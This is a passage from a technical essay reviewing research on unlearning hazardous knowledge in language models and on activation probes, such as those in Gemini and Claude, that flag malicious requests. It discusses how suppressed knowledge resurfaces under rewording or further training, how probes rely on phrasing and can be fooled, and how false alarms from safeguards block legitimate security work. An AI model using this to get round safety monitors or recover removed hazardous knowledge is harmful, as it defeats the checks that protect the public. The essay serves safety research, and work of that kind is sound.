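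Training against 1,500 terms therefore changed how the model continued a story but left much of its knowledge of the story intact. It could still produce some of the names when a question called for them. Of the three claims about terms, this result supports suppression and contradicts constitution. The training also made the model worse on related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films.

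This is an old result on a weak model. Eldan and Russinovich doubted from the start that the method would extend to non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and contains ideas as well as names. Hazardous biology has plenty of technical names, so the shortage of terms may be less of a problem there, but ideas that no single name stands for would be at least as serious a problem.

### Forgetting that depends on the form of the question

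The gap between continuing a story and answering trivia is an instance of a wider problem, which *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) calls form-dependent bias. Unlearning works on knowledge in the form used for training but often fails on the same knowledge in another form. In the paper's running example, a model may refuse to say when the novelist Stephen King was born but still pick 1947 from a list of years.

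Ye and colleagues' benchmark, ORT, asks about 200 famous people in four ways. The first two are plain questions and sentences with a blank to fill. The third, multiple choice, tests the same facts as the blanks, but the model answers with a letter. The fourth repeats the plain questions but makes the model spell its answers one character at a time, which forces it to use different tokens for the same word. They then measured how far unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer.

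The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, a newer Meta model, as percentage reductions from the original probability. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse questions about the chosen person. ROCR is Ye and colleagues' own remedy. The last column covers people the model was supposed to remember, so lower numbers are better there.

| Method | Trained on | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Plain question, people to keep |
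|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Passages | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| NPO | Passages | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 6.4 |
| Rejection tuning | Questions | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| DPO | Questions | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 33.0 |
| ROCR | No training | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 3.5 |

The two methods trained on questions work best on plain questions and have almost no effect on multiple choice. A model that only guesses still gives the right letter some probability, so the multiple-choice figure could never reach 100%, but 4 or 6% is still tiny. Even the success on plain questions is doubtful, because rejection tuning reduced correct answers about people the model was meant to remember nearly as much as those about people it was meant to forget. The model had mostly learned to refuse a certain kind of question.

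Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary passages, and their effects transfer better between plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. They work less well when the answer uses tokens that training never made less likely. Training can make "1947" unlikely after King's name without making the letter "A" unlikely in a multiple-choice question where "A" stands for 1947. This is good evidence that these methods act partly on particular output tokens, and that the fact survives well enough for the model to choose the letter.

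RMU, which Ye and colleagues did not include in this comparison, reacts instead to vocabulary in the question, so it works even on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is only a letter. An unlearned model can thus be sensitive to the wording of the question, the answer, or both.

ROCR, short for rank-one concept redirection, tries to avoid the problem by changing what a name refers to in the model. It edits one weight matrix in a fairly early layer. The developer runs a few sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name. Repeating this with another name, such as "Donald Trump", gives the target activations. A short calculation then finds a change to the matrix that turns the first set of activations into the second and leaves others, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, almost unchanged. After the edit, which takes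 21 seconds, the model gives *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel.

Redirection reduced this model's correct answers about King more than the other methods did in all four forms of question, and it did the least damage to answers about other people. It still lowered the multiple-choice score by only a quarter. It also depends on a name to redirect, so it may do nothing for a question that describes King without naming him. That makes a famous person an ideal target, unlike a skill such as rescuing a slack dough, which has no name whose activations a developer could average.

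### Questions one step away

A fact has consequences as well as wordings. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to test both. It applies 13 unlearning methods, including the Harry Potter one, to three sets of questions: TOFU's invented authors, the Harry Potter books, and ZsRE, a collection of facts about the real world. Suppose that a model should forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. UGBench includes four kinds of further question:

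- **Rephrasing:** which person is Prince Charles's son?
- **Changed subject:** who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?
- **Reversed relation:** who is the father of Prince William?
- **One-step inference:** when is the birthday of Prince Charles's son?

A small model trained to forget the ZsRE facts with gradient ascent still scored 92 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer when the question used another name for the subject, 84 when it reversed the relation and 99 when it was a one-step question. A comparison model that had never trained on those facts scored about 50 on each type, presumably because it already knew some of them or could guess. The method that did best on renamed subjects, with a score of 65, involved no training. It told the model to behave as if it had never heard of the person, and the model often applied this instruction to the other name as well.

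The rephrasing results are harder to interpret. After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B scored 93 on rephrased Harry Potter questions, but it also scored 94 on the original questions. Wang and colleagues had adjusted each method to keep the model's general usefulness at a similar level, so some methods caused very little forgetting in any wording. Those cases provide little evidence about whether forgetting transfers to rephrased questions.

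A later experiment in the same work gives a cleaner comparison, using a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. After RMU, this model scored 57 on the original ZsRE questions, 58 on rephrased ones and 72 on one-step questions, and the other methods showed a similar pattern. So forgetting can extend to rephrased questions without extending to what follows from the fact. But a model may have learned the answer to a one-step question, such as William's birthday, separately from the original fact.

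Wang and colleagues also measured how highly the first token of the correct answer ranked among all possible next tokens at each layer of the unlearned models. After gradient ascent, the token still rose sharply in the ranking in the middle layers and often stayed high through the final layer. The model was evidently still retrieving the fact, and the training had only made it somewhat less likely to appear in the answer.

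Terms do play a part in this retrieval. Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly a model's output responds to small disturbances in each input token, and found it about two to two and a half times as sensitive to the words naming the subject as to other words. Their method, PERMU, adds noise to the tokens that most affect the output so that the model fails to recall the fact, then trains the model towards the predictions it makes in that state. On rephrased questions about ten TOFU authors, this cut the average probability of the right answer to 32%, compared with 53% for the best of the 13 earlier methods and 12% for a model that had never seen those authors. Disrupting the names does much more to block direct recall than to block inferences from the fact. One-step questions remained difficult, with a score of 86 on the ZsRE facts.

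### Sentence structure is also surface form

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that whatever survives a change of vocabulary lies deeper than surface form. It examines why material that a model was trained to forget sometimes returns when developers train the model further on harmless text that does not contain it. The BLUR paper had concluded that text on a related topic brings back the most, but its training sets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues compared equal numbers of steps and counted the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as passages about Harry.

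They then used TOFU to separate topic from sentence structure. The model first unlearned ten invented authors, and they tested whether it could again give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth. One group of models trained on other questions about these authors, such as where they were born or what genre they wrote in. Another group trained on questions with the same structure as the test, "What is the full name of the author born in...", but about different authors.

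Training on questions with the same structure restored far more names than training on text about the same authors, under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the text about the same authors restored no names, even though it contained them, while the questions restored some within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues also gave both kinds of training to a model that had never seen the ten authors, and it produced none of the names. The training had not taught the answers, so they must have survived in the unlearned model.

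The explanation lies in what the unlearning had suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Hina Ameen" consists mostly of a template that recurs in many answers, followed by the few tokens that matter. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's average error on the two parts:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the model was losing the template faster than the name. Training on similar sentences restored the template, and the model recovered the name along with it.

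To prevent this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many different structures before unlearning. The ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the names did not return. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it kept more of its other knowledge. Its average score on the other TOFU authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions.

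The separation between structure and topic is imperfect. The similar questions also asked for the same kind of fact, a name, so the model may have relearned the task of giving a name as well as the phrasing. The main measure of similarity counts the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, which mixes shared words with shared grammar. But the task and the wording are both still different from the authors' names.

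Surface form therefore includes sentence structure as well as vocabulary. If a model stops answering one phrasing of a question but still answers another that uses the same terms, the unlearning cannot have acted on the terms. It may have acted on the question's template, which is no closer to procedural reasoning than a list of names is, so the result doesn't show that the unlearning acted on procedural reasoning. RMU can evidently work without sentence structure, since it lowered WMDP scores when trained on keywords alone. Gradient ascent on hundreds of similar questions seems to depend heavily on sentence structure.

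### When forgetting spreads

Unlearning can also extend to questions a model was not trained on. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to unlearn harmful answers to 100 questions, to refuse those questions, and to keep helping with ordinary requests. They then tested the models on 100 different questions. Averaged over six kinds of test, the share of unseen questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 81% to 6% for Mistral-7B and from 71% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. They call this spread to untrained answers a ripple effect. Training on refusals alone left the share at 62% for both models.

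They explain it by what harmful answers have in common. In a plot of the original model's activations, harmful answers to different questions clustered together, apart from harmless ones. The harmful answers also shared steps and stock phrases. Unlearning made a phrase such as "Here's a plan" extremely unlikely at the start of a harmful answer but barely changed similar openings in harmless ones, so the model was responding to context rather than to the words.

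A test on 100 harmless questions closely related to the forgotten material supports this. The models still gave detailed, useful answers to 97% and 99% of them, including a question about legal uses of a VPN, a tool that had appeared in a forgotten answer. This is much better than the collapses that forget-tokens cause after RMU. Surface wording still mattered, though. On another set of harmless questions, written to sound dangerous, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 4% to about 30%.

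The ripple effect failed where harmful knowledge was dispersed. For example, people can invent persuasive misinformation in many ways that share no common set of steps. The method also struggled with subtle bias and with requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. It worked best on requests with a fairly definite procedure behind them.

This is the strongest evidence here that unlearning can generalize beyond the wording used in training, and shared steps may be part of the reason. But the models may simply have learned to stop whenever they begin to comply with a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues showed that the harmful answers had become very improbable, which fits either explanation. If a model never starts an answer, we can't tell whether it could have worked out the steps.

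### What a recovered answer proves

Euphemism and paraphrase can recover suppressed answers from some models on hazardous subjects too. A recovered answer proves the knowledge was still there if the new wording did not supply it and the model could not have guessed it. The control by Yoon and colleagues meets these conditions well, because a model never trained on the authors in the questions recovered nothing. The comparison model in UGBench scored about 50 without training on the forgotten facts, so a single correct answer there would prove little. A failure to recover an answer proves even less, since another wording might have worked.

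Recovering knowledge by rewording a question does not prove that the knowledge was procedural. A model can still identify King's year of birth in multiple-choice questions, and that fact involves no procedure. A paraphrase may work because a description leads the model to the same stored fact as the name would. The same doubt applies when forgotten material reappears in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

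Testing for procedural knowledge requires problems whose solutions the model could not have stored as facts. In the baking case, a researcher could describe an unusual problem with a dough made from an unusual flour, and compare the model's advice before and after unlearning. UGBench's one-step questions come closest to this, but finding the birthday of someone's son takes much less reasoning than working out how to fix a dough.

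## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

Unlearning is meant to change what a model can do with a dangerous request. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect the request with a probe on the model's activations. Such detectors are relevant to the recognition claim, which is that detectors identify a text's subject by its terms.

### How developers train a probe for malicious requests

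The developer collects requests labelled malicious or benign, runs each one through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. Many researchers record only the last token, because by then the model has combined information from the whole request. The developer then fits the probe to these lists of numbers. A linear probe gives each request a score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that malicious requests tend to score above zero and benign ones below. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

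*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's activations to tell malicious from normal inputs with over 95% accuracy. This held both for models with safety training and for base models, which have had only pre-training. The paper describes the classifiers as judging whether activations are "ethical". On this reading, a model learns to represent harmfulness before anyone trains it to refuse.

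But the training procedure rewards using any difference between the two collections of text. If every malicious example were a question and every benign one a command, a probe that distinguished questions from commands would get a perfect score.

### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind UGBench) tested whether probes had learned harmfulness or something shallower. The team used models from three families, with 4 to 72 billion weights. For each probe, they took at most 500 requests each from one public collection of malicious requests and one of benign requests, and held back a fifth for testing. Accuracy on the held-back requests was consistently above 98%.

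They then tested the probes on collections not used in training. The benign training examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from one of two other sets. On two unfamiliar malicious collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests. On an unfamiliar benign collection, they were right 79% to 95% of the time. The probes therefore failed mainly by classifying unfamiliar malicious requests as benign.

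The form of the requests may explain much of this. Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while one of the malicious training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would make nearly the same mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words or short runs of words occur in each class. On familiar collections, these scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Words are therefore enough to solve the task, but we can't tell from a near-perfect score whether a probe relies on them, because vocabulary, sentence form and meaning all point to the same answer.

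### Changing the subject but keeping the sentence

To separate these cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. If sourdough were the forbidden subject, "How do I feed a levain?" might become "How do I feed a kitten?" They then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions so they no longer had the originals' form. The table shows the percentage of requests the probes classified correctly, with Alpaca as the benign training set.

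| Model | Collection | Original, malicious | Content replaced, harmless | Replaced and rephrased, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

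Replacing the content lowered the probes' accuracy by 63 to 91 points in every collection tested. Accuracy fell because the probes kept firing after the dangerous words were gone. The right answer for a rewritten request is "benign", so an accuracy of 24% means that the probe still flagged 76% of the rewritten requests. The paper's explanation is inconsistent on this point, but its account of the rephrasing experiment makes the scoring clear.

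These probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites, even though the rewrites no longer contained the keyword. The probes therefore relied on the form of the instruction at least as much as on salient terms.

The recovery after rephrasing supports this explanation but could have another cause. Wang and colleagues' probes had tended to classify unfamiliar text as benign, so any rewriting that made a request look less like the training examples might have raised the score. Wang and colleagues don't report how the probes classified harmful requests after the same rephrasing, which would have shown whether meaning contributed. The replacements may also have been imperfect, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose harmless words that resembled the originals in sound or spelling, which can produce odd sentences.

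Terms still affected the probes. XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. An unlearned model makes a similar mistake when it breaks down on a harmless question that contains a forget-token.

*The Illusion of Intent* puts more weight on vocabulary. It measures probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Removing highly predictive words lowered the AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing. A probe that had merely lost its cue should score about 0.5, so the removal probably introduced a new cue that made benign requests tend to score higher than malicious ones. The result is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, since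 the most predictive words in a collection could be the ordinary words that begin its instructions rather than the dangerous nouns.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two benign and two malicious collections. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they report this test only for ordinary requests, not for the rewritten ones or the XSTest questions, so the models' own judgement might depend on some of the same cues as the probes.

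### Training on more varied requests

These probes may have had little chance to learn anything better, because they were trained on a few hundred examples from one malicious source and one benign source. Nothing in that training discourages a probe from telling the two sources apart by their style.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of training. This drop looks much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, although AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable. Fomin also broke the activations into separate features and found that the classifier still used shortcuts, since 28% to 44% of the features it relied on most were useful only because particular collections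 were in the training data.

The choice of benign examples may matter more than the number of sources. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, which pairs its safe questions with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on types of question left out of training, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. This is good evidence that activations can reveal more about a request than its words do.

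Much of that advantage disappeared on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart when they share a topic, since a security analyst and an attacker may ask about the same program. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones that have the same topic and similar framing. Five probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUC above 0.99 on a broad test. On the main set of 70 pairs, they flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

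The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest questions. A probe can therefore avoid flagging safe questions that contain alarming words and still fail to distinguish legitimate work from an attack. The contrast with Wang and colleagues' 40% to 80% on XSTest also shows that results depend heavily on the probe's design. Schwarz took the highest value of each activation across the request instead of reading only the last token, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful examples in a separate sample.

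Even these probes relied on more than word counts. Their AUC on the pairs was 0.70 to 0.86, whereas word-based classifiers trained on the same data scored 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing. When Schwarz trained new probes on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the AUC rose to at least 0.98. But word-based classifiers trained on pairs also reached about 0.95. The wording therefore contained most of the distinction, but neither kind of classifier had learned to use it from the broad training data.

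Developers can also change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. For Llama, asking the model to choose between "malicious" and "benign" added 3.8 points, and using the meaningless labels "A" and "B" added 3.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from the act of classifying, and they do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

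### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have trained probes on more varied data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included attack requests, ordinary traffic and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short examples, which included requests to explain past incidents or to review code for weaknesses.

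A simple linear probe averages its score over every token, which can dilute the effect of a harmful passage in a long text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. The table compares both probes with two Gemini models prompted to classify each request. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

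| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 16.0 |

A probe that responded only to security vocabulary would flag most of the harmless security requests. The selected probe flagged about one in fifteen, fewer than half as many as Flash, and missed the same share of attacks. Broader training can apparently produce a detector that does much more than recognize the subject. The probe may still depend on wording, because harmless requests to explain or review something are phrased differently from requests to carry out an attack. The comparison also includes no word-counting classifier.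 The probe had the advantage of training on harmless security requests, which the Gemini models lacked.

The differences are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, the test sets contained only about 150 harmless security requests and 60 conversations. They also reflect the team's decision, when setting the threshold, to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times worse than one on a harmless security request and ten times worse than a missed attack. The probe missed more attacks in some other test sets, and Kramár and colleagues still regard differences between training data and real use as a hard problem. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The team recommends passing uncertain cases to a language model. Doing this for about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

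Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors each exchange while Claude is answering. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model scores the exchange too, and the final score combines both scores. In a month-long background trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the cases sent on.

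Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology or chemistry, so scientists in those fields could face a much higher rate. In another comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The second stage therefore accounts for much of the low overall rate.

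False alarms continue to affect legitimate work. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag cyber misuse and expected friction for legitimate security researchers. Anthropic warns on a help page that its safeguards, which include more than probes, may still block permitted security work.

### What a detector's cues reveal about a capability

A probe's success is weak evidence about what a model can do. Wang and colleagues' probes were 99.6% accurate on familiar requests for both a 4-billion-weight Gemma model and a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, although the larger model can surely help with far more. Probes on a model's first layer, where it has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98%. Experiments with filtered training data show that models can learn to recognize a subject they cannot reason about.

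The cues a probe relies on are weak evidence of what a capability consists of. Wang and colleagues' probes relied heavily on the form of the instruction, but that doesn't show that the ability to help an attacker consists of sentence structure. A probe's reliance on trigger words is no better evidence that the ability consists of terms.

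## Searching inside the network for hazardous knowledge

Localisation is the search for a limited part of a network on which a capability depends. If researchers could find the part that holds hazardous biological knowledge, developers might be able to disable it without changing the rest of the model. Localisation could also help show whether the capability consists of facts tied to particular terms or a general skill that the model uses across subjects, because the two should look different inside the network.

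### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers know most about how language models store simple facts with a named subject, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention, which is made up of units called heads, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token on its own.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing to find out which of these parts supplies the answer, and at which token. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Random noise added to the tokens of the name cuts this to 0.1%. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, copies back the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

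$$\text{effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored activations}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

In GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations of a single layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the MLPs. Their contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

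In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed the information further, using about 1,200 facts that each of two models already knew. One was that Apple owns Beats Music. They describe three steps:

1. As the model reads the name, its early layers gather information about the subject at the name's last token.
2. The rest of the sentence, such as "is owned by", passes information to the final position, where the model will predict the next word.
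3. Attention heads use that information to pick the right attribute from what the model has gathered at the name.

To see what the model gathers in the first step, they converted the activations at the name into token scores and looked at the top 50 tokens. In the later layers, nearly half of these were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Blocking the final position's access to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

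This is good evidence that terms trigger the recall of facts associated with them. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the model retrieves facts about the Space Needle before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed. If hazardous knowledge consists of similar facts, disrupting the names of organisms and tools should block access to much of it.

But the name itself contains little of the information it helps the model recall. Before any layer had processed the name, the average of its token embeddings pointed to few related words, about 4% of the top 50 in one model and 12% in the other. The layers' weights supplied the rest. Every sentence in these experiments contained the name, so we can't tell from the results whether a description could lead the model to the same facts.

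The last token of the name seems to matter in many models, but the component that retrieves the fact varies. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA families relied mostly on early MLPs, while Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen relied more on early attention. However, one method of disabling attention had almost no effect on the Qwen models, and the result appeared only with a more drastic method. Still, developers probably can't assume that a location found in one family of models applies to another.

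### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Causal tracing seemed to show where developers should intervene. ROME, a companion method, makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model outputs a new, false fact, and its default layer comes from average tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether choosing the layer by tracing works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and tried to overwrite each one at nine layers.

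The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At ROME's default layer, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located in that layer.

The 94.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because edits had an average success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation to explain, and most of it probably came from failures at that layer. Hase and colleagues provide better evidence in a broader test of four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that a strong edit to one layer can override what others have contributed.

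Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a clearer demonstration with truthfulness. They used probes to choose the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A standard edit at those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at random heads often had no effect. Many researchers would have concluded from this, without further tests, that truthfulness was located in the 16 heads.

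Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Editing random heads now often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of training the whole model. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough alone. If an edit works equally well in many unrelated places, its success in one of them is little or no evidence that the behaviour is stored there.

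*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives location a larger role, arguing in response to Hase and colleagues that some kinds of localisation are more useful than others. Tracing methods easily find components near the output, which put a fact the model has already recalled into the requested format. Changing these components leaves the fact available in other formats, much as unlearned models could still pick Stephen King's year of birth from a list. Changing the earlier components that look up the fact was more robust.

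All of these studies have to infer where a model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained models on the personal details of six groups of invented people, and let text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to remove three of the groups. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. A simple method restricted to the weights assigned to those groups erased the details and resisted attempts to recover them.

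So where knowledge is stored can matter a great deal for removing it permanently, though it hardly matters for suppressing an answer. However, Boglioni and colleagues forced email addresses and phone numbers into known places in the network. Ordinary training may not confine anything so neatly, especially not a skill that draws on many kinds of text.

How well unlearning works also depends on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Under all three, models that kept unwanted and wanted knowledge more separate had a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining. If the ability to repair a failed experiment is much the same in harmless and hazardous biology, it would be an extreme case of this overlap.

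### Breaking activations into features

A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

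Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $f$ is the list of features, and $\hat h$ is the decoder's attempt to rebuild $h$ from them. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, which in the basic version minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many active features. The ReLU makes each feature either zero or positive. When feature $i$ is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed direction $d_i$, one column of $W_d$, to the reconstruction.

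The autoencoder learns features without preset meanings, so researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If those texts all concern levains and slow proofs, they might call the feature "sourdough".

### Suppressing biology features

In October 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy, in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used such features to suppress hazardous biology in two small Gemma models from Google. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set it to a fixed negative value $-c$. This changes the activations to

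$$h' = h - (f_i + c)\,d_i$$

With $c = 0$, the intervention just removes what the feature contributed. With a larger $c$, it pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

The first step was to establish which WMDP answers the models knew. One model scored 44.0% on the 1,273 biology questions, but it answered only 172 correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of those 172, it still chose the right answer every time when the question was removed, so the options evidently contain clues. Choosing the longest option gives the right answer 42% of the time across the whole set. WMDP therefore partly measures the ability to guess from such clues, which involves neither hazardous vocabulary nor hazardous reasoning.

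The main example is a feature that is active on text about evolution and natural selection. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on a related question, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The feature's highest natural value was about 11. The probability of the right answer began to fall when the feature was set to around −10, and by −20 the model gave almost all the probability to a wrong answer. This barely affected results on ordinary web text and unrelated exam questions. The new answer was less stable than the old one, since the model still chose the right answer in 5 of the 24 orders of the answer choices.

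Zeroing the feature did not hurt performance, so either other features also carried the knowledge needed for the answer, or this one mostly indicated the subject. In both cases, the negative value worked by adding something disruptive to the activations, which is closer to what RMU does than to deleting a fact.

Farrell and colleagues tested this possibility by keeping the same features as triggers but pushing the activations in unrelated directions. Suppression became much weaker in one model, so the specific directions mattered there. In the other model, suppression worked as well as before, which suggests that the features served only to detect biology and that almost any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

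To suppress more of the benchmark, they chose features that were often active on the biology forget set and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Intervening on 10 to 20 features suppressed a large share of the questions. At a similar level of suppression, this harmed performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary text less. The selection method also shares a weakness with RMU, because comparing virology papers with an encyclopaedia picks out features of the field whether or not they relate to the hazard.

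### Detectors with a fixed reply

Farrell and colleagues changed only the activations, so the knowledge remained in the weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) keeps the general approach but changes the clamping, and reports retaining safe knowledge better than both the original method and RMU. *CRISP* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders but aims to make the unlearning persist.

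A more recent method, ARIA, instead leaves the model's weights unchanged by design. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, record how often each feature is active in a response, its highest value, and its highest value among the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier combines these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system replaces the model's response with "I don't know". Otherwise, it leaves the response unchanged.

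The table compares ARIA with *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which steers activations away from the unwanted subject. Neither method changes the weights. All figures are percentage accuracy.

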